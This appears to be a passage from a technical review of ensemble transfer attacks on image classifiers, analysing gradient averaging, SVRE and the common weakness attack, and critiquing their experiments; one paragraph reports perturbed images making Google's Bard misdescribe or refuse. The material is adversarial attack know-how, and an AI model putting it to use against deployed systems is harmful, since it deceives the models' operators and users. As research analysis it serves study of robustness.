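Suppose that $K$ surrogates have gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$ of length one and that the cosine between them, averaged over all pairs, is $c$. Let $\bar g$ be their equal-weight average. Its squared length is the sum of all the dot products divided by $K^2$. Each of the $K$ gradients has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of different gradients average $c$, so:

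$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \frac{K + K(K-1)c}{K^2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \lVert \bar g \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

With $c = 0.006$ and four surrogates, this is $\sqrt{1.018/4}$, or about 0.50, so the average is about half as long as each surrogate's gradient. With 20 surrogates it is 0.24, and with 64 it is 0.15. As $K$ grows, the length approaches $\sqrt{c}$, about 0.08.

The length $\lVert \bar g \rVert$ is also the average cosine between $\bar g$ and the surrogates' gradients. The dot product of $g_j$ with $\bar g$ is $1/K$ times the sum of $g_j$'s dot products with all the gradients, including itself. Averaged over $j$, this is $(1+(K-1)c)/K = \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$. Dividing by the length of $\bar g$ gives the average cosine, $\lVert \bar g \rVert$.

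Adding surrogates brings the average gradient $\bar g$ closer in direction to a hidden target's gradient, if the target's gradient has the same positive cosine $c$ with each surrogate's gradient as the surrogates' gradients have with each other. With unit-length gradients, the target's dot product with $\bar g$ is $c$ for any number of surrogates $K$, but $\bar g$ gets shorter as $K$ grows, so the cosine $c / \lVert \bar g \rVert$ rises.

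| Surrogates | Length of the average, and its cosine with a typical surrogate | Cosine with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.041 |
| No limit | 0.08 | 0.08 |

So averaging shortens the gradient because it shrinks the part specific to each network. Suppose each gradient splits into a part common to all the models, of length $\sqrt{c}$, and a model-specific part at right angles to the common part and to the other models' specific parts. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the rest, so the common part's share of the average's squared length rises from 0.6% for one surrogate to 2.4% for four and 28% for 64. On this account, a shrinking average is a sign that the ensemble is working as intended.

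The exact value of $c$ matters only for large ensembles. With $c = 0.02$, about the average of the cosines from 2016, the length for four surrogates is 0.51 instead of 0.50. For 64 surrogates, it is 0.19 instead of 0.15, and the floor is 0.14.

By the same calculation, the average gradient of four equally weighted surrogates is about 60 degrees from each member's gradient. Moving along the average therefore raises each network's loss about half as fast as moving along that network's own gradient. The angle gets close to 90 degrees only in much larger ensembles, at about 76 degrees for 20 surrogates and 82 for 64. This contradicts an explanation that Liu and colleagues (2016) suggested when one-step attacks on four networks didn't fully fool even those four. They suggested that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's, so an attack along it needs a large distortion to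 succeed.

All this assumes gradients of equal length, but their lengths often differ. *TREND* (2020), which studies ensembles as a defence, reports that one member's gradient tends to dominate the average, especially when the attack is weak. If four gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long as the others, the average has a cosine of 0.99 with the long one and 0.10 with each of the rest. The result is nearly a single-surrogate attack that still needs four gradient computations, which is much worse than cancellation among gradients of equal length.

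### The claim that large ensembles stall

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the 2016 one) makes the strongest claim about gradient conflict. It argues that ordinary networks' gradients have essentially random directions, so plain averaging causes more conflict as the ensemble grows, until the averaged gradient falls to zero and the optimisation stops.

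As evidence, they compared two optimisers with 1 to 30 surrogates, running each for ten steps and recording the size of the averaged gradient at the image it had reached. With MI-FGSM, the gradient shrank as they added surrogates. With the common weakness attack (CWA), which moves the image on one surrogate after another and looks for flat regions that they share, the gradient grew. They conclude that CWA avoids the conflict and aligns the gradients, and that this makes very large ensembles worthwhile.

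The formula predicts the shrinking but not the fall to zero. With 30 surrogates and $c = 0.006$, the average should be 0.20 times as long as a single gradient, and it would be 0.18 times as long even if the gradients were exactly at right angles. Thirty gradients of equal length cancel completely only if their average cosine is $-1/29$, or about −0.034, and every average cosine above is positive.

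Those cosines may not hold after ten steps of an attack. If the attack reaches a point where no small change improves the average loss, and the perturbation budget isn't what limits it, the surrogates' gradients there must sum to zero. The individual gradients can still be nonzero, but they cancel. In that case the attack has converged on a compromise between the surrogates rather than stalled, though the compromise may not transfer well.

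A saturated softmax is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues (2024) write their objective as an average of losses, but they describe MI-FGSM as backpropagating through the *sum* of the networks' logits. Suppose that, across 30 networks, the chosen label's logit exceeds that of its only close competitor by 1 on average. Averaging the logits leaves an error signal of 0.27. Summing them gives a margin of 30 and a signal of about $10^{-13}$, so the gradient would be practically zero even though the networks agree. The size of the gradient alone therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible.

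The growth in CWA's gradient may not be evidence that the surrogates' gradients align. CWA takes a small step on each surrogate in turn and treats the total displacement as its gradient. If the comparison measured that displacement, the displacement would grow even with no alignment, because 30 equal steps at right angles to each other end 5.5 times as far from the start as one step.

### Short gradients do not make short steps

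MI-FGSM takes steps of the same size even if the averaged gradient becomes very short. It rescales each gradient and then keeps only the signs, so every pixel moves by the full step $\alpha$ whether there is one surrogate or 64. Only a gradient that is exactly zero, or so small that the computer rounds it to zero, can stop the attack.

Gradients that small do occur, but averaging seems to contribute little to the problem. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) counted the test images on which the gradient vanished, meaning its length was below $10^{-8}$, for 15 networks separately and for their average. With conventionally trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the gradient vanished on 0.11% of images for a single network and on none for the average. On CIFAR-10, with a different ResNet, it vanished on 59% of images for single networks and 64% for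 the average. Vanishing gradients are expected in networks so confident that their error signal is close to zero. However, the 15 networks in each test share an architecture and the images are clean, so the pattern could differ late in an attack on models with different architectures.

Success rates also keep rising as surrogates are added, which is evidence against a stall. Liu and colleagues (2024) themselves report this for MI-FGSM in targeted attacks with "cat" as the target label. In the untargeted experiments of Yang and colleagues (2025), the success rate of the equal-weight average with MI-FGSM rose from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with 20.

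### What disagreement in direction costs

The sign function and normalisation don't correct the direction of the averaged gradient. When the average has a cosine of 0.24 with a typical surrogate's gradient, a small step along it raises that surrogate's loss by 0.24 times as much as an equally long step along the surrogate's own gradient. If the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed, the average has the same sign as a given surrogate's gradient on 67% of pixel values with four surrogates, 58% with 20 and 55% with 64. As surrogates are added, the steps stay full-sized, but each one does less to raise any single surrogate's loss.

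Taking more steps can make up for much of this disagreement. In the 2016 experiments, after one-step attacks on four networks, those networks still labelled between 1% and 18% of the images correctly. After 100 steps of an optimiser, with about the same distortion, they labelled none correctly. The optimiser recomputes the gradients as it moves, so it can find directions that suit all four networks, even though the gradients at the starting image were nearly unrelated. A targeted attack on many surrogates with a small budget has less room to find such directions, and Liu and colleagues (2024) found MI-FGSM weakest in this setting.

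They attribute its lower success there to gradient conflict. That may be right, but MI-FGSM and CWA differ in more than how they handle conflict, since CWA also updates on one surrogate at a time and seeks flat regions. A cleaner test would keep the optimiser and the number of surrogates fixed and change only how similar the surrogates are. Yang and colleagues (2025) come close to this with MI-FGSM. They found that four surrogates from four architectural families transferred better than four from any single family, by 2 to 13 points. Related networks tend to have slightly more similar gradients, so if conflict were the main obstacle to transfer, one would expect the single-family ensembles to have transferred better.

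## Variance-reduced updates that attack one model at a time

Xiong and colleagues designed the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) to reduce the variation between surrogates' gradients. They attribute perturbations that work on these surrogates but on few other networks to this variation. SVRE keeps the same surrogates and equal weights, but it finds each step by first taking a series of trial steps that each use one randomly chosen surrogate.

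### An idea from network training

The method comes from training on large datasets. Gradient descent is slow because it computes the gradient for every training example before each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step. This takes much less computation and gives the right direction on average, but the gradient for any single example can point far from the average. Because of this noise, engineers have to shrink the step size over time, which slows progress.

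Johnson and Zhang (2013), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, proposed a correction called SVRG. The algorithm periodically stores a snapshot of the weights and computes the full average gradient there. Each step after that takes the current gradient of one example, subtracts the same example's gradient at the snapshot, and adds the snapshot's full average gradient. For smooth, strongly convex losses, they proved that the expected gap to the best possible loss shrinks by a constant factor from one snapshot to the next. Their guarantees are weaker for neural networks, where they recommend starting close to a local minimum.

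SVRE applies SVRG to attacks by treating surrogates as training examples, but the analogy is imperfect. SVRG reduces the noise that comes from using one example at a time. The equal-weight average has no such noise because it uses every surrogate at every step, just as plain gradient descent uses every example. SVRE introduces sampling noise by attacking one model at a time, then removes some of it. If SVRE beats the average, some other effect of the trial steps must explain it.

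### The algorithm line by line

Write $g_k(x) = \nabla_x J_k(x,y)$ for the gradient of surrogate $k$. At each outer step $t$, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute the full average gradient at the current image: $\bar g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k(x_t)$.
2. Copy the image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and start an empty inner total, $\tilde G_0 = 0$.
3. Repeat $M$ times, for $m = 0, \dots, M-1$:
   - Pick one surrogate $k$ at random.
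   - Correct its gradient: $v_m = g_k(\tilde x_m) - g_k(x_t) + \bar g_t$.
   - Add it to the inner total: $\tilde G_{m+1} = \mu_2 \tilde G_m + v_m$.
   - Move the copy: $\tilde x_{m+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(\tilde x_m + \beta \operatorname{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\big)$.
4. Add the inner total to the outer one, $G_{t+1} = \mu_1 G_t + \tilde G_M$, and move the real image: $x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(G_{t+1})\big)$.

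The clip operation keeps every pixel within the perturbation budget. Xiong and colleagues use ten outer steps, set the step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.6 and both decay factors to 1, and make $M$ four times the number of surrogates.

The last line starts from $x_t$, so the attacker discards the copy after the inner loop and keeps only the total gradient accumulated there. The published algorithm also omits MI-FGSM's division by the gradient's norm, a second difference from the baseline that is unrelated to variance. In an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, gradients grow as the networks lose confidence in the true label, so without this division later outer steps count for more than earlier ones.

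### Why the correction works close to the outer image

Averaging the corrected gradient over the random choice of surrogate gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big[g_k(\tilde x) - g_k(x_t) + \bar g_t\big] = \bar g(\tilde x) - \bar g_t + \bar g_t = \bar g(\tilde x)$$

so the expected direction is the full average gradient at the copy's current position. At the outer image itself, the two $g_k$ terms cancel and the result is exactly $\bar g_t$ whichever surrogate the attacker picked. The first trial step always follows the full average, with no variance at all.

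Further away, the variance depends on how much each surrogate's gradient has changed since the outer image. If no gradient changes faster than $L$ times the distance moved, then

$$\mathbb{E}_k \lVert v - \bar g(\tilde x) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_k \lVert g_k(\tilde x) - g_k(x_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; L^2 \lVert \tilde x - x_t \rVert^2$$

An uncorrected gradient has no such limit, because two surrogates can disagree strongly even at the outer image.

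Suppose there are two surrogates, A and B, and an image with two pixels. At the outer image, A's gradient is (4, 1) and B's is (−2, 3), so the average is (1, 2) and the first trial step brightens both pixels. Without the correction, drawing B would have darkened the first pixel. The table shows what happens next if the gradients have changed only a little and if they have changed a lot. Variance here is the average squared distance from the mean of the two gradients.

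| Change since the outer image | Gradients of A and B | Corrected gradients | Variance before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (3, 2) and (−2, 4) | (0, 3) and (1, 3) | 7.25 and 0.25 |
| Large | (−3, 2) and (3, 1) | (−6, 3) and (6, 0) | 9.25 and 38.25 |

If the attacker draws A in the first row, the corrected gradient is (3, 2) − (4, 1) + (1, 2) = (0, 3). The inner total becomes (1, 2) + (0, 3) = (1, 5), so both pixels get brighter again. Drawing B gives (2, 5) and the same step.

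In the second row, the mean is still correct at (0, 1.5), but the correction makes the variance four times larger. The old gradients no longer resemble the new ones, so subtracting them adds noise. In general, when the surrogates' old and new gradients vary by similar amounts, the correction helps only if the correlation between them is above one half.

### Do SVRE's settings stay close enough?

SVRE's trial steps probably move the image too far for the variance correction to help. Sixteen steps of 1.6 add up to 25.6, more than the entire budget of 16, and a pixel that keeps moving in one direction from the clean image reaches its limit after ten. Yang and colleagues (2025) measured near-zero similarity between averaged gradients at successive steps in an attack with the same step size. If SVRE's surrogates behave similarly, their old gradients would be almost unrelated to the new ones after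 a single trial step, and the correction would roughly double the variance.

Tiny trial steps would restore the guarantee, but then every corrected gradient would almost equal $\bar g_t$ and SVRE would become the equal-weight average. The variance reduction therefore works best when SVRE adds nothing to that average, so any improvement in transfer must come from gradients taken further from the point where $\bar g_t$ is computed.

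It also helps to look at what reaches the outer step. With $\mu_2 = 1$, the inner total is a plain sum. If $n_k$ is the number of times the attacker drew surrogate $k$, and $k_m$ is the surrogate drawn at trial step $m$, the sum is

$$\tilde G_M = \sum_{m} g_{k_m}(\tilde x_m) + \sum_k \Big(\frac{M}{K} - n_k\Big)\, g_k(x_t)$$

The first part is what the attacker would collect along the same path without the correction. The second part compensates for uneven draws by adding old gradients for surrogates that came up too rarely and subtracting them for surrogates that came up too often. With 16 draws from four surrogates, the second part is zero if each comes up four times. That happens by chance in about 1.5% of inner loops, but an attacker can guarantee it without extra computation by shuffling the four surrogates and going through them four times. The correction would then affect only the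 path the copy takes.

These calculations assume that $\bar g_t$ is the average of the surrogates' gradients, as in loss fusion. The published algorithm allows any of the three fusions for the full gradient, and Xiong and colleagues use logit fusion for their baseline. With logit fusion, the surrogates share one error signal, so their separate gradients don't average to $\bar g_t$. Away from the outer image, the corrected gradient then has a constant bias throughout each inner loop.

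### What an outer step costs

Each outer step of SVRE needs $K$ gradients for the full average and two for every trial step, one at the copy and one at the outer image. With four surrogates and 16 trial steps, that makes 4 + 32 = 36 gradients, compared with 4 for the equal-weight average. Over ten steps, the totals are 360 and 40. The ratio is always nine because the number of trial steps, $M$, is set to four times $K$. Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 36.8 minutes for SVRE on 1,000 images and 5.9 minutes for an attack with four gradients per step.

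Some of these gradient computations are avoidable. SVRG recomputes old gradients because storing one for every training example would take too much memory, but an attacker with four surrogates needs to store only four arrays the size of the image. With loss fusion, the first line of the algorithm already computes these gradients, so reusing them reduces the total to 20 gradients, or five times the baseline. Johnson and Zhang mention the same reduction for some convex problems.

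### The original experiments

Xiong and colleagues used the usual 1,000 images and budget of 16/255, and averaged SVRE's results over five random seeds. In the first experiment, they attacked three of four ordinary networks (three from the Inception family and a ResNet) and tested on the fourth. In the other two experiments, they attacked all four and tested on defended models. Three of the defended models had been trained on adversarial examples made on other networks, and nine used other defences, such as JPEG compression and denoisers.

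The experiments were repeated with five base attacks. TIM smooths the gradient to imitate an attack on shifted copies of the image, DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, and SI averages the gradient over five copies with scaled pixel values. Each cell gives two untargeted success rates, first for the equal-weight average and then for SVRE.

| Base attack | Held-out ordinary network | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
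|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8%, 79.0% | 22.4%, 34.1% | 29.4%, 40.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1%, 93.6% | 44.0%, 54.2% | 48.8%, 56.0% |
| TIM | 86.0%, 91.3% | 67.1%, 84.4% | 64.2%, 77.4% |
| TI-DIM | 93.3%, 96.1% | 83.1%, 93.0% | 77.0%, 86.1% |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1%, 98.4% | 94.4%, 97.4% | 89.8%, 93.6% |

SVRE has the higher success rate in every cell. Its lead on ordinary networks falls from 16 points to about one as the base attack improves, partly because success rates are already close to 100%. SVRE still reduces the share of images that fail to fool the held-out network, from 15.9% to 6.4% with MI-FGSM and from 2.9% to 1.7% with SI-TI-DIM.

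The gains against defences are uneven. With MI-FGSM, success rose from 75.9% to 89.1% against JPEG compression, but only from 36.9% to 39.1% against randomised smoothing and from 27.3% to 28.5% against NRP.

Both attacks fooled the four surrogates at least 98.7% of the time, with about the same average loss. In theory, SVRG gives a lower loss on the training examples, which here are the surrogates, but SVRE showed no clear gain on them. SVRE's advantage was in transfer, which the theory doesn't cover.

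The test is also fairly easy for transfer. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022) sets almost the same group of networks apart because their architectures are so similar, and uses a more varied group for its main results. SVRE's original experiments included no transformers as targets.

The ablations varied the inner loop and measured success on the three adversarially trained networks. As $M$ went from 0 to 32 in steps of four, success rose until about 16, then declined. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting when there are too few or too many trial steps. The decline could also occur because the copy eventually moves too far for its gradients to be useful. They chose 16 using the same networks that appear in the third column of the table, so SVRE's results there are probably slightly inflated. They also varied the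 inner step size from 0.1 to 25.6 and found a different best value for each base attack, but kept 1.6 for all of them.

### A fair budget

Both attacks in the table ran for the same number of outer steps, so SVRE used nine times as many gradients. Johnson and Zhang, who invented SVRG, avoided this imbalance in their own tests by plotting progress against the number of gradient computations. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) recommends rescaling convergence rates for the same reason.

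Xiong and colleagues ran one comparison with equal gradient counts, in which the equal-weight average with MI-FGSM took more steps, up to a total of 360 gradients. Its success on hidden models slowly fell, and SVRE stayed far ahead. This rules out the objection that the baseline just needed more steps. Since extra steps made it worse, ten steps were probably close to the baseline's best setting.

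But extra steps are a poor way to use extra gradients. An attacker who can compute nine times as many gradients could instead average over several transformed copies of the image, sample nearby points, or add surrogates. Xiong and colleagues point out that such methods also need many gradients per step, 5 for SI and about 20 for variance tuning, which samples neighbouring images. That is a good argument that SVRE's gradient count is normal, but it doesn't show that SVRE is the best use of those gradients.

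Adding surrogates looks like the strongest alternative to SVRE. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues (2025), going from four surrogates to 20 took five times as much computation and raised MI-FGSM's average success by about 21 points, while running SVRE on four surrogates raised it by only seven. For targeted attacks, Wang, Wu and Chen matched the gradient counts and found that SVRE did not improve transfer.

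SVRE's ablations change the number and size of the trial steps but never remove the correction. An inner loop of 16 uncorrected single-model gradients would take less than half the computation of SVRE's outer step. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from exploring and not from reducing variance. SMER, introduced by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, comes close to this test. It drops the correction and beats SVRE, but it also learns a weight for each surrogate.

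### One model at a time without the correction

In the plain version, which is much simpler than SVRE, the attacker computes one surrogate's gradient at each step, adds it to MI-FGSM's running total and moves the image. With a decay factor of 1, the total soon contains gradients from every surrogate, each taken at a slightly different image. The gradients are averaged over successive steps, and each step requires only one gradient, however many surrogates there are.

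In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) called attacking a different model at each step a longitudinal ensemble. They tested it on ten randomly altered copies of one trained network, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8. Averaged over six starting networks, attacking the unaltered network fooled hidden models 23.7% of the time. Fusing all ten copies at every step raised this to 33.9%. Attacking a different copy at each step reached 30.7%, about two thirds of that gain, with a tenth of the computation. *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories* (2019) proposed a compromise in which the attacker works through batches of four models in series.

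In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on four separately trained networks, attacking the models one at a time in a fixed order beat logit fusion by about three points. Shuffling the order added another 2.6 points, which they attribute to less overfitting to individual models. If each of the ten sequential iterations passes through all four models, the attack computes as many gradients as logit fusion but updates the image 40 times instead of ten, so some of the gain could come from the extra updates.

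Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on whether sampling noise does any harm. They took five sets of four surrogates and attacked a random three of the four at each step, with no correction for the noise. Averaged over the five sets, this succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for attacking all four at every step. Attacking the same three throughout, which takes the same compute as choosing three at random, succeeded only 68.9% of the time.

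They also compared two ways of drawing the models. With two of 20 models per step for ten steps, drawing without replacement uses every model exactly once, and it reached 85.5%. Drawing with replacement, which repeats some models and misses others, reached 83.5%. Covering the surrogates evenly seems to help a little, as the formula for SVRE's inner total would suggest, and it requires no extra gradient computations.

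## The common weakness attack and its search for flat, nearby optima

The common weakness attack (CWA) also updates the image using one surrogate at a time, but it is based on a theory about which perturbations transfer. Chen and colleagues look for an image that lies close to an optimum of every surrogate, in a region where small changes to the image barely alter the loss. They call such a point a common weakness. They argue that an alternative approach, reducing the variance between surrogates' gradients, does not reliably improve transfer.

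### Expanding each loss around its own optimum

Chen and colleagues reverse the sign of the loss, $L = -J$, so the attacker now tries to minimise it. For each model $f_i$, let $p_i$ be the optimum closest to the current image $x$, a point where no small change lowers that model's loss any further. The gradient at $p_i$ is zero, so the second-order expansion has no linear term:

$$L(f_i(x),y) \approx L(f_i(p_i),y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

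Here $H_i$ is the Hessian at $p_i$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. How well the image works on model $i$ depends on how deep the optimum is and how much the loss rises between $p_i$ and $x$.

Chen and colleagues set the depth aside, citing proofs that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. Those proofs concern a network's weights during training, however, and may not hold for the pixels of an image. For the other term, they assume that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models and derive an upper bound:

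$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The norm $\lVert H_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$, and it is small when the loss is flat around the optimum. The expansion is least reliable at the edge of the perturbation budget, where attacks often end up. The loss can have a nonzero gradient at the best allowed image there, and the linear term then does not vanish.

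### Two loss curves on a line

Suppose the attacker can change only one number. The surrogate's loss is a parabola with curvature $h$ and its minimum at 0. The target's loss has the same shape, but its minimum is a distance $d$ away. An attacker who settles at 0 leaves the target's loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$ above its minimum:

| | Optima 1 apart | Optima 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curves ($h=1$) | 0.5 | 2 |
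| Sharp curves ($h=4$) | 2 | 8 |

If the target gives a wrong label whenever its loss is within 1 of the minimum, the attack transfers only when the curves are flat and the optima are close. The gap between the optima can be up to 1.4 when the curves are flat, but only 0.7 when they are sharp.

*LGV* (2022) calls this idea the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis and warns that the flattest possible loss surface is one where the gradient has vanished, so a gradient-based attack cannot make progress there. The sketch avoids this problem only because it assumes that both curves are equally deep.

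### Seeking flat regions

Reducing the Hessian norm directly would require third derivatives. CWA instead borrows sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) from network training, where engineers use it to find flat regions of the training loss. SAM finds the worst point near the current one and then takes a step using the gradient there. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the worst nearby point is approximately one sign step uphill:

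$$x^r = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_t + r\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big), \qquad x^f = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x^r - \alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x^r))\big)$$

The reverse step temporarily raises the attacker's loss, and the forward step then lowers it from there. This favours regions where the loss stays low even after a small push in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues fuse the surrogates' logits for both steps and add the total displacement, $x^f - x_t$, to MI-FGSM's running total. They call this version MI-SAM.

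### Bringing the optima closer together

The attacker does not know where the optima are, but the expansion gives an estimate: $x - p_i \approx H_i^{-1} g_i$, where $g_i$ is surrogate $i$'s gradient at $x$. A small gradient therefore suggests a nearby optimum. At a point where the average loss can fall no further, the gradients sum to zero, so $\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2 = -2\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j$. This leads to the second bound:

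$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j, \qquad M=\max_i \lVert H_i^{-1}\rVert_F^2$$

Larger dot products between gradients give a tighter bound on the distances. Chen and colleagues replace the dot product with cosine similarity because maximising dot products can make the gradients explode.

This replacement weakens the argument. If two surrogates' gradients sum to zero, their cosine similarity is −1 however close the optima are. The two bounds also fit together poorly, because the first treats curvature and distance as unrelated, but $M$ grows as the curvature shrinks, so flatter optima loosen the bound on distance.

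The second half of the attack, the cosine similarity encourager (CSE), raises the cosine without computing any second derivatives. It takes one step on each surrogate in turn, along that surrogate's gradient divided by its length. Write $\hat g$ for such a unit-length gradient. With two surrogates, A and B, a step of size $\beta$ on A moves the image to $x - \beta\hat g_A$. B's gradient there is approximately

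$$g_B - \beta H_B\,\hat g_A$$

where $H_B$ is now B's Hessian at the current image. After the step on B, the total displacement is

$$-\beta(\hat g_A + \hat g_B) + \beta^2\,\frac{H_B\,\hat g_A}{\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Attacking B first gives the same expression with the letters swapped. Averaged over the two orders, the extra term is

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(\frac{H_B\,\hat g_A}{\lVert g_B\rVert} + \frac{H_A\,\hat g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert}\right) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x(\hat g_A\cdot\hat g_B)$$

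The right-hand side is the gradient of the cosine similarity, so the sequence lowers both losses and also pushes the image towards places where the two gradients agree. It can do the latter because it computes B's gradient after the move on A, which shows how B's gradient changes along A's direction.

The approximation omits a correction proportional to the cosine. Chen and colleagues support the omission with a heatmap of the omitted matrix, which shows values near zero. This is weak evidence, because the products of a unit vector's entries are tiny when the vector has 150,528 entries. Other groups have measured near-zero similarities between networks' gradients, which is a better reason to ignore the correction.

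### The combined attack

CWA replaces SAM's forward step with the sequence of steps on individual surrogates. At each outer step, MI-CWA, the version with momentum, does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the fused-logit loss and make a copy of the image one reverse step uphill.
2. For each surrogate in turn, compute its gradient at the copy, divide it by its length, add it to an inner running total and move the copy downhill along that total with step size $\beta$.
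3. Add the copy's total displacement from $x_t$ to the outer running total, and move the real image by $\alpha$ along its sign.

With $n$ surrogates, the common weakness attack takes $2n$ gradients per outer step, twice as many as MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues use ten steps with $\alpha = 3.2$ on the 0 to 255 scale, a reverse step of about 1.1 and $\beta = 50$.

The value of $\beta$ is hard to reconcile with the derivation, which assumes tiny steps. If $\beta$ uses the same 0 to 1 pixel scale as the other settings, a unit-length step spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by 1/388. Multiplying by $\beta = 50$ changes each value by about 33 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the budget. Clipping would hold many pixels of the copy at the limit, far from where the expansion applies. In the ablation, success rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off or fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise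 to more weight on the cosine term, but it could also come from taking gradients further from the current image, as in SVRE.

The general form of CWA uses three optimisers for its reverse, inner and outer steps, and the attacker can replace any of them. In SSA-CWA, the inner gradients come from the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), which randomly alters the image's frequency content. SSA uses 20 gradients per surrogate at each step, so with $n$ surrogates SSA-CWA needs $210n$ gradients over ten steps, compared with $20n$ for MI-CWA. Liu and colleagues (2024) later ran SSA-CWA with up to 64 surrogates.

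### The original results

The main experiment used the usual 1,000 images and budget of 16/255. The six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained XCiT-S12, which is a vision transformer. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences. The table gives untargeted success rates, averaged over each group from the figures that Chen and colleagues report for each target:

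| Targets | MI-FGSM | MI-SAM | MI-CSE | MI-CWA | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | 82.1% | 88.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| 8 adversarially trained | 37.2% | 43.4% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| 7 other defences | 87.2% | 93.8% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 97.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the sequential steps. The search for flatness adds about six points on its own, but over all 31 targets MI-CWA beats MI-CSE by only 0.1 points and uses twice as many gradients. In a separate test without MI-FGSM's momentum, adding the reverse step to CSE lowered success on all 16 ordinary networks and raised it by one to five points on the eight adversarially trained ones.

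The extra computation does not explain CWA's lead over MI-FGSM. CWA uses as many gradients in five steps as MI-FGSM does in ten, and it still beat MI-FGSM at every number of steps tested. SVRE averaged 78.3% over the 31 targets, but the comparison with it is less reliable. Chen and colleagues list $30n$ gradients for SVRE, which implies an inner loop only a quarter as long as Xiong and colleagues recommend.

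They also attacked Google's Bard chatbot on 100 images, using three image encoders as surrogates. An attack succeeded if Bard misdescribed the image, said it could not see the image, or refused to answer. With a budget of 16/255, SSA succeeded on 22 images and SSA-CWA on 43. With a budget of 32/255, the counts were 57 and 70.

### The gain depends on the surrogates

The appendix repeats the experiment with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. The next table compares MI-FGSM and MI-CWA with and without the two adversarially trained surrogates. It omits AlexNet, which has no MI-FGSM figure in the appendix, and the seven other defences, six of which protect a ResNet-50.

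| Targets | Four ResNets: MI-FGSM, MI-CWA | All six surrogates: MI-FGSM, MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary convolutional networks | 85.9%, 95.0% | 87.4%, 98.3% |
| 3 ordinary transformers | 58.3%, 53.1% | 63.8%, 87.7% |
| 8 adversarially trained | 34.8%, 36.7% | 37.2%, 75.1% |

Against ordinary convolutional networks, CWA helps with either set of surrogates. Against adversarially trained networks, it gains 38 points with all six surrogates but only two with the ResNets, and against transformers it does worse than MI-FGSM with only the ResNets. The extra surrogates do little for MI-FGSM. On the hardest targets, neither CWA nor the full set of surrogates achieves much without the other. This may help explain CWA's weak results in some later reruns.

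In the ResNet-only test, SSA-CWA was the best attack on the convolutional networks, but plain SSA beat it on all three transformers and on seven of the eight adversarially trained networks. Even so, Chen and colleagues conclude from this test that SSA-CWA is still the best attack.

The interaction may arise because CWA rescales each surrogate's gradient to the same length. Adversarial training usually makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input pixels, so in ordinary logit fusion the four ResNets probably outweigh the two robust surrogates. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that in other attacks the rest of the ensemble outweighs the one surrogate that resembles the target. They did not compare CWA with an equal-weight average of unit-length gradients, which would test how much of the gain comes from this rescaling.

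The measured gradient similarity between surrogates is only slightly higher with MI-CWA than with MI-FGSM, with an average cosine of 0.193 compared with 0.185. If those averages include each of the six networks paired with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1, the average between different surrogates rose from about 0.022 to 0.032. Between surrogates and targets, it rose from 0.024 to 0.032.

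### Does flatness decide transfer?

In *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), Fan, Li and colleagues challenged the common belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. They derived an upper bound on how much the loss changes between a surrogate and a target. The bound depends on the difference between the two models on clean images and on the sizes of the surrogate's gradient and second derivatives at the adversarial image. They define flatness as a small gradient, which they point out doesn't guarantee small second derivatives.

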